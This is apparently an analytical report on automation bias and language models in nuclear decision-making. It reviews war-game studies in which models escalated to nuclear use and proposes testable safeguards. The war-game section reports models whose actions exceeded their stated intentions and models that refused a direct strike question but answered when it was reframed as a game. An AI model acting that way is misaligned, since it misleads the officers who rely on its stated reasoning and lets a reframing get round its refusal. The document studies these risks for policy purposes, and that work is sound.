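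The officer coordinating the ship's air defence knew that Iranian military aircraft transmitted both civilian and military signals, so the civilian signal was not enough to identify the plane. The officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the airliner was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The captain, Will Rogers, then received a report that an F-14 had taken off. Like the officers who telephoned NORAD in June 1980, the crew had consulted an independent source, but they misread it.

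Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which blamed the crew for misreading radar data under the pressure of combat and passing faulty information to Rogers, according to leaks reported in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. When the Pentagon released the findings, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The inquiry faulted one officer for not verifying what he told Rogers. The secretary of defense approved the findings but withdrew an administrative censure, according to a memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's published *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

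During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American fighter jet, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Patriot system had misidentified the jets, and the crews did not stop it. A Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Patriot's computers identify each object and display it as an icon on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explained. The operators had very little time to question an icon that showed a friendly jet as an enemy missile.

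The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The identification systems had also worked poorly, and the military had no way to combine data from the Patriot's radar and other sensors, so an operator who doubted an icon had little else to check it against. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes a passage in which the board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

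Training had made matters worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the sky had atrophied. The board still judged the Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Including the two friendly jets, there were 11 engagements, which gives a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. A report from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

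### Advice with seconds to decide

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the Patriot deaths partly to an established practice of using the automated settings by default. To study when people rely too heavily on a machine, they gave an aircraft-identification test to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Horowitz also worked on the survey experiments about automated nuclear threats.

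Participants learned to tell their own country's military planes from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten planes with features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

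People changed their answers in 23 per cent of rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the rate varied with their AI background, a score that combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated rate rose from 20 per cent at the lowest scores to 25 per cent in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people with no experience of AI distrust it, a little experience makes them overconfident, and people with a lot of experience have learned its limits.

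The curve measures how often people changed their answers, including when they were right to. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice planes correctly, hardly better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The results of those who did worst in practice support the explanation better. Among them, the share of changes that were correct rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. If the same pattern holds in the armed forces, an officer who uses chatbots every week but has never studied how they fail may be near the peak of the curve.

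Two of the same researchers and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, later gave the test to people with military training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets, tested in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a member of the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

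The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, while the description had little effect on the comparison group. The cadets' response is sensible if the testing resembled the real task. But a nuclear warning program could be described the same way even though its engineers had only simulated attacks to test it on.

The result is encouraging, but the study's conditions were very different from those in a command post. The cadets were students who volunteered for a small bonus in their course, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that military training caused the difference. They also left the harder rounds out of this comparison, because in those rounds one of the three features was completely hidden and nobody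 could verify the advice. An officer in the first minutes of a missile alarm faces much the same problem, because radar cannot yet confirm or rule out an attack.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, a tendency called algorithm aversion. They conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who keeps a correct answer that the algorithm has confirmed has not rejected its advice. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and AI advice appeared in 44 per cent of those rounds, or about 519. The analysis covers 516. Including the rounds in which the algorithm agreed probably also makes the cadets look slightly worse at resisting wrong advice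 than they were. They were better at the task than the other group, so wrong advice contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to give in.

The researchers cite the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion because the crew overrode a correct identification by Aegis. The Navy's history supports this only in part. The crew trusted a different piece of electronic data, a military signal that an operator had wrongly attached to the airliner.

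People may not check software more carefully as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That fits the case of Petrov, who doubted the satellites partly because they were new.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in pathology, the branch of medicine that examines tissue for disease. Time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more common, because participants moved their answers further towards the software's mistaken ones. The setting was civilian and the researchers only simulated the time pressure. If a similar effect occurred in a crisis with minutes to decide, advisers who accepted a mistaken assessment would also rely on it more heavily.

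### Language models as leaders

The damage automation bias does depends on the advice, and early war games suggested that language models would give aggressive advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five models play invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Companies have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

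The best-known newer study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Payne, a researcher at King's College London. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on those of the Cold War, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation in writing, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

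At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the 95 per cent figure as nuclear signalling, which is a threat or show of force. The paper reports 95 per cent both for tactical use by at least one side and for signalling by both sides. The table shows how far each model went, as a share of the 14 times it played a side, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

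| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Some of the escalation was accidental. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with one that was one to three steps more extreme, and told only the player whose move it had changed. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, while Gemini chose the only deliberate one. The table records moves after any accident, so it may also overstate how often the models chose the levels below all-out war.

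GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. It lost every game without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one setting and be dangerously aggressive in another, so testers should vary the time pressure. Because the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. The deadlines also marked the end of a game the model was losing, unlike a deadline set by incoming warheads.

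The models' written reasoning was fluent and often perceptive, discussing credibility, bluffing and the opponent's beliefs much as strategists do. But their insights often did not change their moves. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in the same turn. Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real strike, predicted only another threat, and then lost to a full nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 described a set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident in the same turn escalated the conflict to all-out war. An adviser reading such text might assume that a recommendation had allowed for a danger because the text described it well.

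Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake. At the higher levels of escalation, its actions went beyond its announcements in most turns. A model that behaved this way towards the officers it advised would be seriously dangerous, but the game tested only how Claude treated an opponent.

No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a small concession to surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made concession harder to learn than escalation, or that the models avoided concessions to protect their reputations. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action in a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. In a real nuclear war, the side that gains ground might also lose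 its cities. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and expected newer models to replace these three soon, which has since happened.

### Whether the model or the game escalates

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own war game expecting the models to escalate, but at first the models did not. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

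League and Dawson suggest that the objective causes the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whose essay they answer, blame the training data, in which arguments for deterrence and coercion greatly outnumber arguments for backing down. The disagreement matters for decision support because a government could fix a bad objective by changing its instructions, whereas a bias from training would affect the model in every task. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, the free choice of goals and the free choice of moves.

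Even if they are right, the result is only partly reassuring. Military staffs work towards objectives their government sets, and "resolve this dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one. The version of the game that led to nuclear use may be the closest to how a planner would use a model.

The language and framing of the instructions also affect how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the final decision in a ten-round contest over a fictional resource, and varied only the language of the instructions. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese rather than English. Only one side in the game had nuclear weapons, and launching them won immediately without any possible retaliation,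 so the result does not show what the models would recommend against a nuclear-armed opponent. Touchent also found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. An officer who sees a model refuse a direct question therefore cannot assume that it would also refuse to rank nuclear options in a planning exercise.

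### Language models as advisers

In Payne's games the models gave the orders, whereas the US military wants AI for decision support. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested something closer to that role by asking eight models to recommend what a government should do. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or conflict that might escalate. In those 76, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers put each of the nine nuclear-armed states in the deciding role and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

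The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of the escalation answers, and Claude never did. They recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could help normalise them.

Part of the contrast with Payne's 95 per cent arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which a nuclear weapon was ever used. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 32 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from the scenarios and rules of Payne's game or from the models themselves. Because the chance of nuclear use accumulates over repeated decisions, a low rate in single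 answers is only limited reassurance if a government consults a model many times during a long crisis.

The models' answers also varied, with all five runs giving the same answer for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer in a hurry would probably ask only once and would not know that asking again might have produced different advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

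The models' answers depended more on which country was deciding than on added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Averaged over all eight models, 31 per cent of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when North Korea was deciding, and 10 per cent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. At the assessment stage, however, an analyst who asked a model what North Korea was likely to do might get a more alarming answer than the evidence from that crisis supported, and so see an ambiguous radar track as more threatening.

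The study has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether experts would have answered more cautiously or consistently. Its menu had four ways to escalate and one way to hold back. It did not include asking for more information, which could be the most useful advice during a missile alarm. When the researchers offered "none of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, though most of the alternatives they proposed resembled an existing option. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up for official use, with its own instructions, documents and tools, might behave differently.

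### Putting people and models together

None of these studies observed an officer taking advice from a language model. The "algorithm" in the aircraft tests was only a label on advice that the researchers had made right or wrong at random. The researchers could count mistakes because each plane was either friendly or hostile. Nobody can mark advice to threaten nuclear use as right or wrong in that way, so it would be much harder to tell whether a president's advisers had trusted a model too much.

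Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's AI could contribute to a nuclear war by reinforcing leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading them with information. The aircraft tests provide little evidence about overload because each participant received one short piece of advice at a time. A president on an emergency conference call might receive a dozen, some of them from the same program through different channels.

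The experiments also tested people alone, whereas command posts are organisations. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures required staff to trust a program more than its accuracy justified, errors would follow even if no individual was biased. They suggest testing this with teams. Team size may matter too. They report that one US Army corps using the Pentagon's Maven targeting software needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If warning centres adopted similar software and commanders cut staff, they might also cut the people who telephone radar sites to check what the radar is detecting.

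## Proposals for making human control testable

In the aircraft-identification experiments, researchers could count how often people accepted wrong advice. The Lima statement does not require governments to make such a count, so a government can keep the promise without knowing how many machine errors its warning officers would catch. Since 2024, several researchers and former officials have proposed testable rules. Like the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), they aim to turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards".

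### A ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan, who distrust human-in-the-loop promises, propose a numerical test. The United States and China would agree on the highest acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 a year, and each would arrange its command system to stay below that limit. They do not want the two governments to withdraw the Lima promise, but a system would pass or fail on its calculated risk, whether or not a person approved the last step.

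The method comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators at first told operators which safety features to install, without estimating how likely each kind of accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 instead traced the sequences of failures that could end in a release of radiation and estimated the probability of each. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large release less than once in 1,000,000 years of operation. The commission uses skydiving to explain this type of rule, which would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but allow either a rip cord or an automatic device to open it.

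A ceiling of this kind would cover all five stages, because a false satellite report and a bad recommendation both count if they lead to a launch. It would also take into account software that lowers the risk. For example, Agahi describes a program that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. If such a program removed most false reports, the calculated risk would fall, but a ban on AI in warning systems would forbid the program.

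To calculate the risk, engineers would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with one failure and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan sketch a tree that starts with an AI program producing false threat data, but they give no numbers.

| Step | Expected operators | Operators with automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| False threat reports a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that redundant systems miss one | 0.01 | 0.01 |
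| Chance that operators miss it | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a launch order follows | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidental launches a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 in 1,000,000 |

The first column gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, which is ten times the ceiling. In the second column, the operators accept half of the false reports that reach them, and the result is fifty times the ceiling. Both command posts have a human in the loop, and the Lima statement treats them alike. An examiner could tell them apart by feeding false tracks into exercises and counting how many the operators reject.

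These results cover one kind of failure, but the ceiling applies to all kinds combined. The starting rate may also be too low, since American computers displayed false attacks on four days between November 1979 and June 1980. With four false reports a year, the result in the first column would be 4 in 100,000.

### When the safeguards share software

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier safeguards have already failed. The operators' figure must be the chance that they miss an error that the redundant systems also missed. If the operators work from separate data, that chance may be close to their ordinary rate of 0.1. But if their screens show only the output of the program that the redundant systems run, an error that got past those systems will look correct to the operators too, and their chance of missing it is close to 1.

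The redundant systems have the same problem if they run the program that made the original mistake. If they repeat that mistake one time in five, instead of missing one error in 100, the result is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000 a year, which is 2,000 times the ceiling. Testers who examined each part separately, using randomly chosen errors, could still report the reassuring figures of 0.01 and 0.1.

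Reactor engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when a single flaw disables both a system and its backup. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, lists avoiding "a single shared vulnerability" among the safeguards that armies could copy from nuclear command. A government could buy its backup from a different supplier, but two companies that train their programs on the same simulated attacks may produce programs with the same blind spots.

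Saltini and Pan doubt that anyone can do the calculation well. They admit that their methods handle human behaviour and organisational habits poorly, which is one reason the American regulator still requires several layers of protection as well. They write that governments "may well discover" that they cannot quantify the risk with confidence, or that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. They think the attempt would be worthwhile anyway, because it would show how little a bare promise of human control guarantees.

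The absence of an accidental launch since 1945 cannot show that the yearly risk is below a ceiling of 1 in 10,000,000. Even if the risk had been 3.6 per cent a year, several hundred thousand times higher, the world would have had about one chance in 20 of getting through those 81 years without an accidental launch.

An official who wanted to buy a particular program could also choose convenient figures. Entering 0.01 instead of 0.1 for the operators in the first column would lower the result to the ceiling without changing anything in the command post. The result would then give the same false comfort that Saltini and Pan find in the human-in-the-loop promise. The tree is probably more useful than the total because whoever draws it has to write down which safeguards depend on the same data.

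The risk ceiling also needs to be combined with the older promise of human control. Without that promise, a government that calculated a tiny risk for a crewless trigger, like the one Surikov's team designed for Perimeter, could install it and stay within the limit.

### Fail-safe reviews

A government can look for shared weaknesses without agreeing on a number. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls on every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic study of how to protect nuclear and related systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research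 Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write that the United States conducted one in 2022. They want future reviews to examine technical failures in AI models and threats to information security.

Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaves as its designers intended, that engineers can test it adequately, and that human judgement is central to decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that all three assumptions may fail once AI is involved. It also says that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team would therefore need people with each kind of expertise.

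The team would first have to find out where the software is used. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission for data analysis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). That remark does not identify the programs or the decisions they feed into. For each program, the team could ask whether officers still see the separate sensor feeds, which other posts run the same program, and how long staff could work with it switched off. The team could then rank the answers using the criteria for lower-risk uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, which also include low stakes and a way to isolate the program when it fails.

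A review of this sort in the spring of 1980 might have caught the weaknesses behind the June alarms, because both were visible in the design before any chip failed. NORAD's filler message had the format of a real attack warning, and NORAD's officers could not see what they were sending.

A review describes a system only as it was when the reviewers examined it. A machine-learning program may behave differently after it is retrained, so a government that reviewed its forces every ten years would soon be relying on a review of software it no longer used. A rule that reopened the review whenever a warning program was retrained would fix this, but it would slow updates. The review also wouldn't force anyone to act. Its findings would be secret, and a defence department could ignore them.

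### Labelling what software wrote

Shanahan's call for disclosure of generative AI concerns information that enters nuclear planning from outside the command system. A recent case shows why he might worry. During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation, describes armed troops preparing to board, with military aircraft already in the air. Officials looked into the report only then, and learned that the analyst behind it had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

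The story rests on anonymous sources, and no nuclear forces were involved. With a disclosure rule, the officers planning the operation would have known about the chatbot when the report reached them. They might still have trusted the report, but they would have had a reason to ask for the evidence before aircraft took off.

The label works only if people keep it when they copy or summarise a report. If one analyst marks a report and a second summarises it without the mark, the officers on an emergency conference call will not know that software was involved. An agency could check compliance by comparing its AI tools' logs with its finished reports, though this would not catch an analyst who used a private phone. If the rule covered every use, including correcting grammar, most reports would soon carry a label and readers would learn to ignore it. A label saying "software identified the cargo;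 nobody has checked the photographs" would be more useful than one saying "AI-assisted".

In his 2025 article, Shanahan asked for labels and also for studies of AI in the conventional systems around the nuclear forces, with red teams (groups assigned to make a system fail) looking for hidden influences. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) repeated the warning about hidden influence and hoped that Trump and Xi would begin to turn the principle agreed in Lima into concrete measures.

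### Proposals for Washington and Beijing

Two weeks before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who had both taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published suggestions in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems.

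A rule that a person must order any cyberattack on nuclear command systems would address a danger that the Lima texts leave out. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country whose warning network it damaged would have minutes to judge whether a war was starting. That country might detect the intrusion but could hardly prove that no person had ordered it. Compliance with a stricter rule, against any attack on the other side's nuclear command, would be easier to judge because intention would not matter, but neither military is likely to give up the option of such an attack in a major war.

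Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different amounts of automation. The UN talks on autonomous weapons offer a possible starting point. According to a 2024 UN report, which Su and colleagues summarise, operators should know enough about the weapon and the situation, be able to exercise judgement and limit the weapon's tasks, and be able to interrupt it or turn it off. For a warning officer, this might mean knowing how often the warning program is wrong, seeing data besides its output, and having permission to overrule it, all of which an examiner could test. But Russia rejected the idea of "meaningful" control in the same talks, and the United States prefers the term "human judgement".

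Jiang's last suggestion is a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. AsiaOne reports that Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has doubts about the idea. Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon incident of February 2023, and she expects that nobody in the Chinese system would want to talk until the top leaders had settled on a response, which might take days. A hotline for missile alarms would therefore need Chinese officers authorised in advance to answer and give basic facts. Governments could test that by calling without notice and timing the reply.

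Neither government has endorsed these proposals, although the United States announced a channel for AI incidents after the September meeting. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the channel came with no means of enforcement or verification. She calls the channel and the accompanying dialogue confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals, and thinks people should judge them as such, not as arms control.

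### Firebreaks and rules of conduct

Daryl Kimball's September 2026 editorial in Arms Control Today suggests that the major nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to prevent AI from taking actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. The editorial does not describe a design. One possibility is a gate that would open only when an officer entered a code, placed between the warning software and the equipment that raises alert levels or composes launch orders. Engineers could test it by feeding a simulated attack into the software and checking that the equipment did not respond.

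Such a gate would stop a machine from acting, but not people whom the machine had convinced. In June 1980 it was people who ordered the bomber crews to start their engines. Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism based on AI companies' 2024 promises about models with intolerable risks. This would also depend on people, because someone has to notice the fault before shutting the program down, and the staff must then be able to work without it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had lost some of the skills they needed to take over when the automation failed. A warning centre could maintain such skills by regularly running shifts with the software off.

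Su and colleagues also propose restricting what militaries do with AI rather than the technology itself. They cite two agreements between Washington and Moscow. In the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the two navies promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's passing ships. A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covered harmful interference with command networks. A modern version could keep AI-guided drones away from missile submarines and early-warning radars. A captain who saw a drone following a submarine would know the rule had been broken without reading the drone's code.

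Other countries may own the drones, however. Su and colleagues report that in 2024 and 2025 AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, warning aircraft and strategic bombers. A treaty between Russia and the United States would not have bound Ukraine, which was defending itself against an invasion. Rules of conduct also would not stop a program in a country's own warning centre from misreading a satellite image.

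### What an inspector could see

Most of these measures would let a government test itself. It is much harder for a rival to check the result.

| Measure | What another government could observe |
|---|---|
| Numerical ceiling | A figure calculated from secret data |
| Fail-safe review | An announcement that a review took place |
| Disclosure of generative AI | Nothing, unless a report leaks |
| Firebreak | A demonstration on equipment that its owner chose |
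| Hotline | Whether someone answers, and how fast |
| Ban on approaching submarines or radars | The drone, though perhaps not who sent it |

New START, which expired in February 2026, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed inspectors to look at the front of a missile and count the objects that might be warheads. Warheads are bulky, and a government has to move one to the missile to add it. Warning software would be harder to inspect because a military can copy a program perfectly and replace it in seconds. An inspector who examined a computer in the morning would know little about what it was running that afternoon. Even with a genuine copy of the program, the inspector might not learn much, because nobody can tell from a machine-learning program's parameters how it would respond to a strange reflection on high clouds. The inspector would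 have to run tests, and the owner would know which ones to prepare for.

The inspected government also has a good reason to refuse. Anyone who learned how a warning program separates missiles from false tracks would learn something about how to fool it, and anyone who learned which posts must agree before an alert goes out would know which to attack first. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* predicts that verification will remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Saltini and Pan see the same problem with bans on particular kinds of software and conclude that broad safety goals are more practical. Those goals may be easier to agree on, but a rival could not check the calculation either.

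Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania that launched a project on AI and nuclear risk in November 2026, is more hopeful. It argues that the commercial origins of AI help, because companies' testing practices are already partly public. Two governments could refer to a published standard in an agreement without describing a secret program. For instance, each could promise that no model enters its warning network until it has passed the same public tests for overconfidence. They would still have to trust each other's reported results, but they would know which tests those results came from. However, a public test for chatbots would measure little of what matters in a program that reads radar.

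Perry World House also argues that people exaggerate the problem of rapid technical change, because what matters is how fast militaries adopt AI, and they adopt it slowly. That leaves more time for negotiation than the pace of new models would suggest. The Pentagon's low priority for nuclear uses of AI supports this, though language models have spread faster in intelligence offices.

Because inspectors can do little, Su and colleagues expect most of the practical work to happen inside each country, through safety standards and rules for contractors. The British defence ministry told Parliament in February 2025 that research on the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. Outsiders have to trust such statements, as they do the Lima promise. Domestic rules are still worth having, because a warning program that fails in testing endangers its owner even if no rival learns of the failure.

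### More time to decide

Some measures would reduce the danger of a mistaken launch regardless of what software a country used. In an editorial, Kimball urges nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. If a country gave up launch on warning, its president would not have to decide within minutes, based on a program's assessment, whether to launch, and a false alarm would become clear when no explosion followed.

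If ending launch on warning cut the chance that a launch order follows a false report from 0.01 to 0.0001, the yearly risk in the invented event tree would fall to 5 in 100,000,000, half of the ceiling, even with operators who accept half of the errors. In the case where every safeguard shares the same program, the risk would fall a hundredfold, to 2 in 1,000,000, with no change to the software. That is still twenty times the ceiling.

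The military objection is that a country that waited would have to trust its submarines, mobile launchers and communications to survive. A president might also abandon the policy during a crisis if the forces could still fire in minutes. Physical steps, such as storing warheads away from missiles, would be harder to reverse and easier for satellites or inspectors to monitor. But a government that began returning warheads to its missiles during a crisis might appear to be preparing an attack.

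Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding more firmly to postures that allow a rapid launch. They quote a retired Chinese rocket force officer, Yang Chengjun, as saying that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land, and note that India's newer missiles travel in sealed canisters that allow crews to fit the warheads in advance. They suggest that talks may be possible because all these countries face the danger of launching on a mistaken AI warning.

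Kimball also wants nuclear states to agree that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A government that agreed would be promising not to answer with a nuclear strike if an AI-guided drone or a cyberattack damaged its nuclear forces. No inspector could verify that promise before a war.

Another possibility is to require a second person to approve a launch. Torges counts this among the safeguards that check a leader's own orders, and observes that leaders often resist such safeguards but readily accept protections against hackers and forged orders, which strengthen their control. A second official would be most useful with separate advisers and direct access to the sensor reports, because someone who joined the same conference call and read the same assessment would probably make the same mistake as the leader.
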